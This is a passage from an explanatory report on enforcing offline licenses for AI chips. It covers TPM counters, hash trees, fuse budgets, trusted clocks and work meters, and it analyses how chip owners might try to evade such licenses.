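A chip may have to protect several records, such as its largest used license ID, its remaining allowance and its settings. A hash tree reduces them to one top hash, as in the database of Maheshwari and colleagues. Their scheme relied on a processor that ran only trusted programs. Sarmenta and colleagues wanted the TPM to be the only trusted part of the computer, so they proposed a new TPM command to check the hash tree.

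Each record in the tree holds a count for one purpose. To raise a count, the computer and the TPM would go through four steps.

1. The computer sends the record, along with the hashes that the TPM needs to calculate the top of the tree.
2. The TPM calculates the top hash and compares it with the one in its protected memory. If they differ, it refuses.
3. It raises the count in the record by one, calculates the new top hash and stores it in place of the old one.
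4. It signs the new record and returns it.

The computer sends three hashes for eight records and only 32, or 640 bytes in total, for 4.3 billion, because each level of the tree doubles the number of records. Sarmenta and colleagues estimated that each operation on a tree of that size would take 1.7 seconds, with 0.9 seconds for the signature and about 0.4 each for the hashing and the write to memory. They could not test this on a real TPM because version 1.2 did not have the command.

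The method needs protected memory that the TPM can rewrite, because the top hash changes completely with every update. A chip with only fuses can't store the hash that way, but it could sign a record containing the top hash and the number of burned fuses, and burn one more fuse whenever anything in the tree changes. The tree lets one counter protect any number of records, but each update still uses a fuse, so a chip that is short of fuses would have to bundle several changes into one update.

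Sarmenta and colleagues also used their counters to build count-limited objects, which are encrypted keys or data that the TPM will use only while a certain counter is within a set range. A key limited to three uses has a counter that rises with each use, and the key no longer works after the third. The TPM checks the counter before it uses the key, so other software on the computer cannot use the key without raising the counter. The owner may be able to raise the counter without using the key, but would only lose uses by doing so.

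Several objects can share a counter. For example, an authorizer could send an owner 50 encrypted licenses and let the chip open any 20 of them. Another variant can move between TPMs without changing the total number of permitted uses. It might let an owner transfer an unused license from a broken chip to its replacement without asking the authorizer, if the old chip still works well enough to raise its counter.

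The 2006 paper describes a slower, log-based method for the TPMs that people already had. All records share the TPM's one usable counter. Each time the counter goes up, the TPM signs a note naming the record the increment was for. To prove that a record is current, the computer presents every signed note since that record last changed. If the counter has risen 1,000 times for other records, anyone reading the record has to check all 1,000 notes. A power cut at the wrong moment can leave a gap in the log, and then nobody can be sure that any earlier record is still current.

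Two years later, Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues used this log to check limited permissions offline in *Offline Count-Limited Certificates*. The issuer signs a certificate that names the holder's counter device and its current count. To use the certificate, the holder presents a complete signed log from that count onwards, with a fresh nonce from the checker in the last entry. The checker rejects a single-use certificate if it appears twice in the log. The checker doesn't need to remember past transactions or contact anyone else.

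In such a scheme, an AI chip could be the checker and a TPM beside it could be the counter device. The chip would then need very little rewritable protected memory, but the authorizer would also have to trust the TPM. One TPM might serve all the AI chips in a server, since each log entry identifies the certificate it belongs to.

### The fuse budget

Petrie suggests storing used licenses in the unused part of a chip's fuse memory and guesses that "maybe 10s or 100s" of bits are free. If each license burns one bit, the chip can accept only as many licenses in its lifetime as it has spare bits.

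If a chip has 100 spare bits and must run without interruption for five years, or 1,825 days, each license must cover 18.25 days. Petrie's example license, which lasts 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz, would need 269 bits over the same period, and daily licenses would need 1,825. Petrie proposes larger licenses to save bits, but the authorizer must then wait longer for a chip to stop. In the 100-bit example, a diverted chip that has just loaded its license keeps working for another 18 days.

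Larger licenses also save bits only while the chip stays on. In Petrie's design, the remaining allowance is lost when the power goes off, so each restart uses up a new license. If a chip restarts every *R* days and a license lasts *L* days, the chip needs ⌈*R*/*L*⌉ licenses between restarts, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. *B* spare bits therefore last *B* × *R* / ⌈*R*/*L*⌉ days.

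| License length | Restarts | Bits needed for five years | Time until 100 bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.25 days | None | 100 | 1,825 days |
| 6.8 days | None | 269 | 680 days |
| 1 day | None | 1,825 | 100 days |
| 18.25 days | Weekly | 261 | 700 days |
| 6.8 days | Weekly | 522 | 350 days |
| 1 day | Weekly | 1,825 | 100 days |

With weekly restarts, 100 bits last only 700 days, and making the licenses longer than a week does not help. The 6.8-day license does particularly badly because it runs out a few hours before the restart, so the chip has to load a second license and then loses almost all of it. An authorizer that knows how often an owner restarts his chips should therefore make each license last slightly longer than the usual time between restarts.

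An average also doesn't show days of unusually heavy use. If a faulty power supply restarts a chip 100 times in an afternoon, and the firmware loads a stored license at every start, the chip could burn all its bits and never accept a license again. Someone who wanted to damage the owner's business could cause this deliberately. Loading a license only when there is work to do, and limiting how many the firmware loads in a day, would be safer. Firmware updates would also use bits if the ratchet draws on the same supply of fuses, and quarterly updates over five years would need 20.

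### Saving the remaining allowance

A chip could save its remaining allowance before it shuts down and reload it when it restarts. But the saved record is a kind of license, so the owner could restore it repeatedly unless the counter rises each time the chip loads it.

Saving the unused allowance burns more fuse bits than it spares. If the chip with 18.25-day licenses and weekly restarts forfeits its allowance at each restart, it burns 261 bits in five years, one for each license it loads. If it saves the allowance, it needs only 100 licenses but burns another 261 bits to cancel the saved records, for a total of about 361. Saving gives the owner the full value of every license, but the chip runs out of fuses sooner. If the authorizer is willing to issue replacements, forfeiting is the better choice for a chip that has only fuses.

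Rewritable memory makes regular saves practical. Saving hourly takes 8,760 increments a year, or 43,800 over five years, which is well within the range of a 32-bit counter. A 12-bit counter, such as those in the standard for mobile phones, allows only 4,095 increments and would run out after 171 days of hourly saves. More frequent saves give a more exact record, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that writing to flash is slow and that constant updates could wear it out.

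An attacker can choose when the power fails. Suppose the chip records its use once an hour. If the power goes off 59 minutes after the last save, the record misses 59 minutes of work. This would rarely happen by accident, but a dishonest owner could cut the power just before each save, many times a day, and the chip would record almost none of its work.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two remedies. A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, can power the chip just long enough to copy the exact count into flash when the main power fails. Or the chip can add a fixed amount to its recorded use at each start, which would be a full hour if it saves hourly. An owner who loses power at random moments would then lose half an hour of allowance on average each time, or about 0.3 percent of the week if it happens weekly. The chip has to save the new figure before it begins any work. Otherwise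 a second power cut would bring back the old figure, and the owner would gain the unrecorded time.

The capacitor gives a more exact count, but it has to work during a power cut, just when an attacker would want it to fail. If the owner can disable it, the chip loses any usage counted since the last save. Rounding up does not require anything to work during the power cut. A design could use both, rounding up only when there is no valid final record.

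Strackx developed a system called ICE for a similar problem, in which isolated programs on ordinary computers have to keep their latest data through crashes. He designed it to reject old data and to let an honest user carry on after a sudden loss of power. ICE does not write to protected nonvolatile memory for every update, and it remains secure even if an attacker cuts every source of power. On existing hardware it was almost five times as fast as writing to a TPM's memory, and Strackx expected dedicated hardware to make it about 100 times faster still. A computer-checked proof supports the security claims. An AI chip would still need ICE's hardware, so the system suits future designs more than chips already sold.

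### If the power fails halfway

Petrie's chip marks a license as used before it credits the allowance. Once a chip saves its allowance, that order matters a great deal.

Suppose the chip credits 18 days from a license, saves the new total and then loses power before it marks the license as used. After the restart, the chip still has the 18 days, but the license looks unused. The owner could load it again to get 36 days, and could repeat this as long as he can control the power. If the chip marks the license first, the owner can lose up to 18 days in a power loss between the two steps. This order protects the authorizer, but lawful owners will sometimes need a replacement license.

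The chip can avoid both results by making the two changes together. It keeps the old record and writes a new one that shows the license as used, includes the larger allowance, and has the next counter value. Then it raises the counter. Only the old record matches the counter before this step, and only the new one matches afterwards, so the chip finds one matching record when it restarts, whenever the power failed. That record shows either an unused license and the old allowance or a used license and the larger one, so the owner neither gains nor loses. The chip must not start any work on the new allowance until the counter has risen.

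This depends on the increment either happening completely or not happening at all. Sarmenta and colleagues make the same assumption about the top hash in their tree, and acknowledge that the TPM 1.2 standard did not guarantee it for the chip's memory in general. They thought extra circuits inside the TPM could make a half-finished write very unlikely. After a power cut, their system checks whether the increment went through by presenting the TPM with the record, its count raised by one. If the TPM rejects the record, the computer requests the increment again.

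### What is known about current AI chips

There is very little public evidence on spare protected memory in AI chips. According to the H100 product brief that Petrie relies on, protection against older firmware comes from a "CEC device" that checks the firmware before the processor may start.

The passage does not specify the size of the secure memory behind this protection, whether it consists of fuses or rewritable cells, or whether it is inside the main processor or in the device that checks it. If the memory is in a separate device, the owner may be able to reach its connection to the main processor, which would need a way to confirm the count.

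To work out a real budget, an authorizer would need to know how many bits remain unburned when a chip leaves the factory, whether firmware can still burn them afterwards, and what else the manufacturer has reserved them for. Only the manufacturer can easily answer these questions. O'Gara and colleagues add that existing counters and memories were designed to resist different attackers, so someone would have to test them again for this purpose. They expect this to be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation, and suggest using reprogrammable chips as a stand-in.

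## What a disconnected chip can know about the time

A counter cannot measure a record's age, so a license with an end date also needs a clock. The chip's owner has physical possession of that clock too.

### Three kinds of time

Calendar time is the shared date and time of day. Computers usually store it as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

Without outside help, a processor can measure the time since it was powered on. An oscillator, often a quartz crystal, produces a regular signal, and a counter adds up the ticks. The counter starts when the machine powers on, so a reading of 3,600 seconds only means that the machine has been running for an hour. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of how attackers can interfere with digital clocks, explains that system software turns this count into a date using the oscillator's frequency and the current time from a network. A disconnected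 chip cannot get the time from a network.

A clock that never runs backward guarantees only that each reading is at least as high as the one before. To maintain this guarantee across restarts, the chip has to store its latest reading in memory that the owner cannot return to an earlier state, just as it does with a license counter.

The wording of a license determines which kind of time it needs. "Valid until noon on 31 March 2027" requires calendar time. "Valid for 30 days after activation" requires a count of elapsed time that continues while the chip is off. "Valid for 500 hours of running time" requires only the time since power-on and a protected total from earlier sessions.

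O'Gara and colleagues see calendar time as a way to prevent stockpiling. If a license has a date after which the chip will no longer activate it, an owner cannot save up a year's worth of licenses and use them later. This activation deadline is easier to enforce than an end date, because the clock has to be right only when the owner loads the license. After that, the chip could meter its work instead of tracking the date.

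### Stopping or slowing the clock

Nasrullah and Anwar list four properties of an ideal clock: it never goes backward, it runs at a constant rate, that rate matches a reference clock, and it counts from the same starting point as the reference. Preventing the owner from setting the clock back protects only the first property. A license that ends on 31 March will never expire on a clock stuck at 1 March, even though that clock never goes backward.

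Slowing the clock also extends a license. If the clock runs at a fraction *r* of its true speed, a license for *L* days lasts *L*/*r* days, so a 90-day license lasts 180 days at half speed.

Ordinary clock errors are much smaller. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers on the internet use to set their clocks, allows for an error of 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day. Over 90 days, this adds up to about two minutes. Cheap quartz crystals can be wrong by several minutes a day. An error of five minutes a day would add up to 7.5 hours over 90 days. An authorizer could tolerate either error, but not an owner deliberately slowing the clock.

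The owner may not need to change any stored number to do this. A crystal's frequency depends on its temperature, so someone with physical access can alter the clock's speed by heating or cooling the crystal. This violates the assumption that the oscillator's surroundings stay normal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that continuously corrects for temperature and pressure, with sensors that trigger a protective response if their readings look abnormal. For example, the chip could delete the private keys it needs for licensing.

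Software can also slow a clock by converting ticks to seconds using the wrong frequency. Suppose a chip's power management lowers its speed from 1.7 to 1.2 gigahertz, but the clock software still uses 1.7. The clock then runs at 71 percent of its true speed, and a 90-day license lasts about 127 days. Recent Intel processors avoid this with a counter that ticks at a fixed rate regardless of core speed. A license clock on an AI chip would need a similar counter.

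### Why a signed timestamp cannot enforce an end date

Suppose the authorizer publishes a signed, dated message every day, and the owner copies these messages to the chip. A valid message dated 1 March proves that it is now 1 March or later, but not how much later. In June, the owner can still present the 1 March message and withhold all later ones. The chip then has no evidence that a license ending on 31 March has expired.

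Storing the latest timestamp in protected memory prevents the owner from reusing an older message, but it can't force him to provide a newer one. Nasrullah and Anwar describe a case in which researchers replayed recorded messages from NTP's broadcast mode and kept a computer's clock stuck at one time. The computer had wrongly assumed that a message that had just arrived had also been created recently. To avoid this, a device has to request the time in a way that no old answer can satisfy.

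Signed timestamps still give the chip a lower limit on the current time. If its clock reads 10 February and a valid message is dated 1 March, the clock is behind and the chip can move it forward. An authorizer could put the signing date in every license, so that the owner cannot load a new license without correcting the clock. The error from a slow clock would then not build up from one license to the next, although a 30-day license would still last 60 days if the clock ran at half speed.

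The authorizer could also require a new timestamp every week, but the chip would need a reliable clock to measure the week. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for firmware. A security processor would block the AI chip unless its owner installed updates regularly, for example every three months. This would work only if the security processor could measure that interval correctly.

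### The limit that a challenge provides

A challenge gives the chip an upper limit on the time as well as a lower one. The chip sends the authorizer a nonce when the chip's local clock reads *a*. The authorizer signs the nonce together with the current time, *T*, and the reply arrives when the chip's clock reads *b*. Let *t* be the true time when the reply arrives.

1. The authorizer signed the reply before it arrived, so *t* is at least *T*.
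2. The authorizer could not have signed the reply before the chip sent the nonce, because nobody could predict the nonce. The reply is therefore no older than the time that passed between *a* and *b*.
3. If the local clock is accurate, *T* ≤ *t* ≤ *T* + (*b* − *a*).

The chip also has to allow for errors in its own clock. Suppose the local clock advances by between 1 − *ρ* and 1 + *ρ* seconds in each true second. The true wait could then have been as long as (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *ρ*), which gives

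*T* ≤ *t* ≤ *T* + (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *ρ*).

If the authorizer's clock could also be wrong by a few seconds, the chip has to widen the range by that amount at both ends.

For example, suppose the owner of an air-gapped chip carries the messages by hand. The chip sends its nonce when its clock reads 1,000 seconds and receives the reply at 173,800 seconds, so *b* − *a* is 172,800 seconds, or 48 hours. The reply gives the time as noon on 1 March. If the local clock is accurate, the true time when the chip receives the reply is between noon on 1 March and noon on 3 March.

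A possible error of 15 parts per million adds only 2.6 seconds to the upper limit. But if the clock could be running 32.5 percent slow, the true wait could have been 71.1 hours, and it could already be 11:07 on 4 March. If the owner could stop the clock during the wait, *b* − *a* would be close to zero, and the chip would accept a weeks-old reply as new.

The local clock's rate continues to matter after the reply arrives. When the clock later reads *c*, the chip can calculate that

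*T* + (*c* − *b*)/(1 + *ρ*) ≤ *t* ≤ *T* + (*c* − *a*)/(1 − *ρ*).

If the local clock has counted 30 days since the reply and its error is at most 15 parts per million, the true elapsed time is within 39 seconds of 30 days. If the error can reach 32.5 percent, the true time could be anywhere from 22.6 to 44.4 days.

To prevent anyone from using a license past its end date, the chip must stop when the latest possible time reaches that date, so lawful owners can lose some of their licensed time. In the hand-carried example, the chip could stop up to two days early. If the designer had to allow for a clock that runs 32.5 percent slow, a chip with an accurate clock would stop a 30-day license after only 20.25 days, even with an instant reply. An accurate clock that is hard to tamper with therefore benefits lawful owners too.

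Using the latest possible time also removes the incentive to delay replies. NTP normally assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. If an owner held back a reply for two hours, NTP would set the clock about an hour behind. Under the rule above, the same delay moves the chip's estimate two hours later, so the owner loses licensed time.

If the chip measures the wait using time since power-on, a restart makes *b* − *a* meaningless. The firmware then has to discard the nonce and send a new one. Unless an air-gapped chip's clock had a battery, the owner would have to keep the chip running until the reply came back.

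### What satellites and networks add

Satellite signals can bring calendar time into a data center with no network connection. But ordinary GPS time signals are unsigned, so a receiver cannot verify that they are genuine. The owner of an AI cluster also controls the receiver and its antenna. O'Gara and colleagues name two services that may offer more protection: the authenticated signals of Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, and a commercial service called Satellite Time and Location.

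Authentication prevents an owner from inventing a date, but he could still record a genuine satellite signal and replay it later. A nonce from the chip can't prevent this, because satellites broadcast the same signal to everyone and do not respond to individual chips. Like any other signed timestamp, the signal therefore establishes only the earliest possible time. The latest possible time has to come from a local clock, and O'Gara and colleagues note that a secure clock near the chip may be needed to protect against replay.

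A connected chip can send a nonce to a time server and usually gets a reply within a fraction of a second, so it can determine the date almost exactly. But the owner can disconnect the cable at any time, and the chip then depends on its own oscillator. Nasrullah and Anwar estimate that keeping the oscillator's crystal at a steady temperature in a tiny oven may reduce drift from several minutes a day to a few seconds.

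They add that a device can easily detect when its time server suddenly becomes unavailable. This helps on a machine that is normally online, but an offline license has to work without a connection for weeks. The chip therefore can't treat a missing server as a sign of tampering, and has to keep widening its range of possible times until it receives another reply.

### Clocks with and without a battery

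Hardware clocks differ most in what happens when they lose power.

| Clock | What it counts | When main power fails | When the battery fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor's time counter | Ticks since power-on | Restarts from zero | Has no battery |
| TPM 2.0 clock | Total time powered on | Stops, then resumes from a saved value | Does not rely on one |
| Battery-backed real-time clock | Time since someone set it | Keeps counting | Loses its reading |
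| SGX trusted time | Seconds from a reference point | Keeps counting | Restarts with a new random label |

A battery-backed real-time clock has its own oscillator and keeps running while the rest of the machine is off. It can therefore time a 30-day license even if the chip is off for 20 of those days. If the battery fails, the clock may restart from a default date years in the past. Firmware that accepted this date would make every expired license valid again, so the chip needs a way to tell that the clock has restarted.

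Intel built such a check into SGX's trusted time service. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang) describes a battery-backed clock in the computer's chipset. Intel intended it for computers that cannot reach a time server, and listed license expiry in DRM as one use.

Each time a program reads this clock, it receives a number of seconds and a label called the epoch value. The label depends on a random number that the clock redraws whenever it restarts, for example after someone replaces the battery. If two readings have the same label, the difference in seconds is the time elapsed between them; otherwise, the program must not trust the difference.

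The SGX service does not provide calendar time, so a program that needs the date has to get it from a remote server and then add the elapsed seconds. For example, if a server confirms that it is noon on 1 March when the timer reads 5,000,000, it is noon on 31 March when the timer reads 7,592,000. After a battery change, an offline license based on this clock would have to stop until the chip completed another challenge.

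The time reading also had to pass through the operating system, which the attacker might control. Nasrullah and Anwar point out that a compromised operating system could delay the reading. A delayed reading, like an old timestamp, shows only that the current time is no earlier than the time it gives. The service had assumed readings would arrive promptly. A program with a second trusted timer could have measured the delay and allowed for it.

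Intel has since withdrawn the service from Linux, along with the SGX counters. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) dates the service's deprecation to 2020. According to Intel, SGX programs on server hardware have no access to these platform services, so the machines that matter for AI clusters could not use the service anyway. Some cloud providers use a remote time source instead, according to a support page that Intel last reviewed in August 2021.

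### The TPM's clock

TPM 2.0, the newer version of the TPM, keeps two measures of time in milliseconds. The *tpm2_readclock* manual page from tpm2-tools defines "time" as how long the TPM has been on, and "clock" as its total powered-on time since someone last cleared it. The TPM also counts its resets. If two readings show the same reset count and nobody cleared the TPM between them, a program can tell that no reset occurred in that time.

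The TPM's clock can be set forward but not back. In a copy of the TPM 2.0 code that Linaro hosts, the command for setting the clock rejects any value lower than the current one. A computer could use this command to set the clock to calendar time, but the clock does not advance while the TPM is off, so after a weekend without power it would be two days behind. Without outside correction, the clock is suitable for a license for a fixed amount of powered-on time, but not for one with an end date.

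The TPM saves its clock to nonvolatile memory at regular intervals. In one set of example values published by iPXE, the interval is 2^12 milliseconds, or about 4.1 seconds. If the power fails between saves, the clock resumes from the last saved value and may repeat a few seconds it has already counted.

The TPM has a flag called "safe" that warns when its clock may have gone backwards. "Yes" means that the TPM has not reported a higher clock value before. In the version of the code hosted by Google, the flag changes to "no" after a shutdown in which the TPM could not save its data properly, and returns to "yes" after a later save. A license check should therefore block work while the flag is "no". If the TPM saves every 4.1 seconds, this would delay a lawful owner by only a few seconds, and a dishonest owner could not gain working time by repeatedly cutting the power before a save.

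The TPM can also make a key's use depend on these values. According to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policycountertimer*, a policy can compare the clock, the reset count or the safe flag with a set value. An authorizer could use this to create a key that works for 30 days (2,592,000,000 milliseconds) of powered-on time. Clearing the TPM restarts the count, so the design would also have to ensure that the key stops working after a clear.

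The clock's speed is a more serious weakness. Bettinger and colleagues warn that a TPM's owner can set its clock to run up to 32.5 percent fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 30-day key would last 44.4 days. TPMs are designed for owners who want the correct time, but in offline licensing the owner may want a slow clock. An authorizer would need a TPM whose clock rate the owner could not adjust, or would have to shorten every license to allow for the slowest setting.

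### Time inside protected programs

Since Intel withdrew its service, researchers have looked for other ways to provide trusted time inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general term for features like SGX. Newer versions of SGX let a protected program read the processor's time counter directly. But the operating system can still interrupt the program and may change the counter before the program resumes. Another Intel feature lets the program detect these interruptions, but not measure how long they lasted.

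After an interruption, a system called Triad gets the time from protected programs on other machines, or from a remote time server if none of them can provide it. Bettinger and colleagues built a public version of Triad in 2025 and tested three copies on one computer. Without any attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day. The team attributed this to Triad measuring the clock's speed over about a second, whereas NTP takes between 16 seconds and 36 hours. This drift would be harmless for a license lasting weeks.

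The attack experiments exposed two flaws in Triad. Its speed measurement was reliable only if no attacker controlled the network delays, so an operating system that did control them could make the clock run fast or slow. Triad also let a program adopt another machine's time whenever it was later than its own. This prevented clocks from going backward but made them all follow the fastest one, so a single compromised machine could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far into the future. In a cluster with dated licenses, that could make every license expire early.

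*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) changed both parts of the design. It measures the clock's speed over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, and corrects it in small steps. The machines compare their clocks but no longer copy one another. With a check every 64 seconds and a permitted drift of 15 parts per million, a clock may differ from the time server by at most 960 microseconds.

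TriHaRd tolerates an attacker who controls the operating systems of fewer than half the machines, and it needs regular contact with a time server. An offline licensing scheme can't rely on either condition because, as with ROTE, the owner may control every machine in the cluster, and may have disconnected them all.

Another system, T3E, takes the time from a TPM and lets a program use each reading only a limited number of times. If the operating system delays the next reading, the program runs out of uses and stalls. Bettinger and colleagues consider the right limit hard to choose because it depends on the program, its workload and the hardware. An AI chip that already meters its work could similarly permit a fixed amount of computation per reading. Withholding the time would then stop the chip, but a slow TPM clock would still extend the license.

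Some newer TEEs protect an entire virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares its hardware with others. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect the virtual machine's time counter even from the software that manages the machine. TDX, for example, detects a shifted counter and reports an error. The counter could therefore reliably measure *b* − *a* if the owner attacks only through software, but it does not supply the date or keep counting without power. The trusted computing base is also larger because it includes a whole operating system.

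### The clock in the flexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) is a proposal to put an AI chip and a separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The security processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, which could include a requirement for an unexpired license. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) calls for a real-time clock that is covered by the enclosure's tamper detection and can resist "any clock-specific tampering attacks". The report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also lists a reliable real-time clock among the security processor's requirements.

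The memo rightly treats tamper detection and resistance to clock attacks as separate requirements. An enclosure can prevent the owner from replacing the clock or changing its reading, but heat still passes through its walls, and the main power supply usually comes from outside. The clock therefore needs temperature correction, a protected power supply and a known limit on its error. The memo does not specify that limit, although the calculation for a challenge needs a value for *ρ*, and without one an authorizer could not decide how early to stop a chip.

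The memo also requires the security mechanisms to work without external power, and suggests batteries or a continuous supply during shipping. If all power fails, one option it gives is for the chip to destroy itself. That might be justified if the tamper sensors had stopped working, because someone could have opened the enclosure undetected. If only the clock had failed, it would be excessive. The chip could instead stop and wait for the authorizer to answer a new challenge, so a lawful owner with a dead battery would lose some working time but not the chip.

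## Counting work instead of time

A license for an amount of work needs a count of something that happens as the chip computes, but not a calendar clock. The count only approximates the computation the authorizer wants to limit, and an owner can look for ways to do more computation per unit counted.

### Four things a meter can count

O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of the quantities a license could limit. The main ones differ from one another in how they behave when the chip is idle or its owner is dishonest.

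| Quantity | What it measures | How it can undercount | Does an idle chip use its allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | Ticks of the chip's clock while it is on | The meter misses ticks, or counts a clock that does not drive the arithmetic | Yes, unless the chip slows or stops that clock |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations performed | The work moves to arithmetic units without a meter | No |
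| Memory transfers | Data moved between the processor and its memory | Software reuses data inside the processor and moves less of it | Hardly any |
| Energy | Joules, or watts multiplied by time | The sensor reads low, or power reaches the chip by another path | Yes, but more slowly |

Arithmetic operations are closest to what regulators want to limit. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers that can have a fractional part. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for pausing large training runs. They chose operations as the main trigger because the measure is objective and policymakers already use it.

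The meter has to cover every arithmetic unit on the chip that can multiply matrices, because neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication. O'Gara and colleagues associate floating-point units with high-accuracy matrix multiplication and integer units with high-speed matrix multiplication. A meter on the floating-point units alone would therefore miss the work of a model converted to integers. The designer would also need to decide how much an operation on short, imprecise numbers should count compared with one on longer numbers.

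If a license limits memory transfers, the amount of work it allows depends on how well the software uses memory. If a program performs 100 operations for each byte it moves, a license for 10^18 bytes covers 10^20 operations. Rewriting the program to perform 300 operations per byte triples the work the license covers, without any tampering. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider memory and interconnect measurements useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to serve as the main threshold.

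Counting energy has a similar weakness, because a chip at a lower voltage and clock speed can usually do more operations per joule. Idle chips also use up the license, because they still draw power. If a chip draws 700 watts at full load and 100 watts when idle, a license with enough energy for one week at full load would last an idle chip seven weeks.

Energy has the advantage that someone outside the chip can measure it too. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that data centers already meter their power, and gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An inspector could compare the building's consumption with the totals from the chips' own meters. However, the inspector could not tell AI training from a climate simulation using the building's meter alone. Ansari found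 no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

### Why Petrie counts clock cycles

Petrie gives four reasons for using clock cycles:

- They are the closest measure of how long a chip has been in use, which is a simple basis for regulation.
- His design only has to switch chips on or off, so it does not need a finer measure.
- Every AI chip can count its cycles.
- AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

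The first three are mainly arguments for simplicity. Petrie thinks the firmware would probably be easier to write than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some of its processors in 2021, because a cycle counter doesn't have to distinguish mining from other work, as those limits did.

A cycle count also includes cycles when the chip is idle. O'Gara and colleagues describe cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations in AI training, but this holds only while the chip is busy. Two chips that each use up a license for 10^15 cycles may have done very different amounts of arithmetic, and one of them may have done none. The count reliably gives only the maximum number of operations. If a chip can perform at most *w* operations per cycle, a license for *N* cycles permits at most *wN* operations. For an assumed chip with a peak of 500,000 operations per cycle, Petrie's example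 license of 10^15 cycles permits up to 5 × 10^20 operations.

This maximum does not depend on the speed of the clock that drives the arithmetic. If the owner halves that speed, the license lasts twice as long, but the chip works half as fast. A license timed by a separate calendar clock lacks this protection. Suppose it permits *L* seconds of use, the chip runs at *f* cycles per second and performs at most *w* operations per cycle, and the owner slows only the calendar clock to a fraction *r* of its true speed. The chip can then perform up to *wfL*/*r* operations, so halving the calendar clock's speed doubles the maximum work.

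This protection works only if the meter counts the same clock that drives the arithmetic. The fixed-rate counter that suits a license clock would be the wrong choice here, because an owner who could slow it without slowing the arithmetic would get extra work from the chip, just as he would with a slow calendar clock.

An owner can still get more useful work out of each cycle when memory limits the chip's speed. Suppose one step of a program needs six seconds of arithmetic at full speed and ten seconds of memory transfers, and the chip does both at the same time. The step takes ten seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for four of them while their cycles count against the license. If the memory has its own clock, the owner can lower the arithmetic clock to 60 percent, and the step will still take ten seconds but use 40 percent fewer cycles. The license then covers 1.67 times as many steps.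 The chip still cannot exceed *w* operations per cycle, so an authorizer should set the license size from the chip's peak performance, not from the average performance of ordinary customers.

### Meters that check each other

Petrie warns that attackers might make a meter undercount by tampering with its signal wires or through other physical attacks, which he considers hard to prevent in general. Following the RAND report, he suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. He rates redundant meters as medium in importance, below secure boot and protected memory.

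Two clocks with a known speed ratio are easy to compare. If the arithmetic clock should tick 17 times for every 10 ticks of another clock, but the chip records only 9, one of the counts is wrong.

Different meters can also be checked against each other. If a chip can perform at most 500,000 operations per cycle and its cycle meter shows 10^12 cycles, it can have performed at most 5 × 10^17 operations. If its operation meter shows 10^18, one of the meters must be wrong. A reading of many cycles with few operations is less conclusive, because it could mean either that someone has tampered with the operation meter or that the chip was idle. A power reading could help distinguish these cases, because an idle chip should draw less power than a busy one.

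These checks work only if the meters do not share a weak point. If both readings reach the checking circuit over the same wire, interference with that wire can falsify both. The designer also has to allow some difference between the meters, because sensors are not exact. With a tolerance of 2 percent, an owner could hide up to 2 percent of the chip's work without failing the check. A much smaller tolerance would cause more false alarms.

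Petrie says that a failed check has to trigger a destructive action, such as discarding the rest of the current license. Suppose an attempt at tampering goes unnoticed one time in 20. If a failed check has no consequence, the owner can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes 20 attempts on average. If the owner loses a full license of 6.8 days with each failure, the average of 19 failures before the first success adds up to about 129 days of lost computing on that chip.

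The penalty for a failed check depends on how much of the license is left. An owner who waits until the license has almost run out risks little by failing a check, and could gain a lot by stopping the meter, so the chip should also refuse any new license until the authorizer has dealt with the failure. It needs to record the failure in protected storage, or the owner could erase the penalty by clearing the chip's working memory.

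This protection would also burden honest owners. If each chip averages one false alarm every ten years, an owner of 100,000 chips will have about 27 a day. Software could reissue that many lost licenses, but arranging 27 inspections a day would be much harder.

### Where the chip checks its allowance

An accurate meter is useless if the chip can run without checking the reading against its allowance. Petrie lists skipping this check as a separate attack, and proposes tying the check to operations that the chip must perform often and that an owner cannot easily disable.

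If the firmware makes the comparison only when a program starts, for instance, a program that runs for a month is checked only once. This works only if programs are short. Secure boot has the same limit, because a chip that is already running does not go through it again. O'Gara and colleagues describe secure boot as an extreme form of throttling, because a chip with the wrong firmware does not start at all.

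The chip does not have to make the comparison very often. A chip that runs at 1.7 gigahertz and checks once a second can exceed its allowance by at most 1.7 billion cycles, which is less than two millionths of Petrie's example license. Ensuring that no useful work can avoid the check matters more. A designer could build the check into the circuit that passes instructions to the arithmetic units, so that no instruction goes through once the allowance reaches zero.

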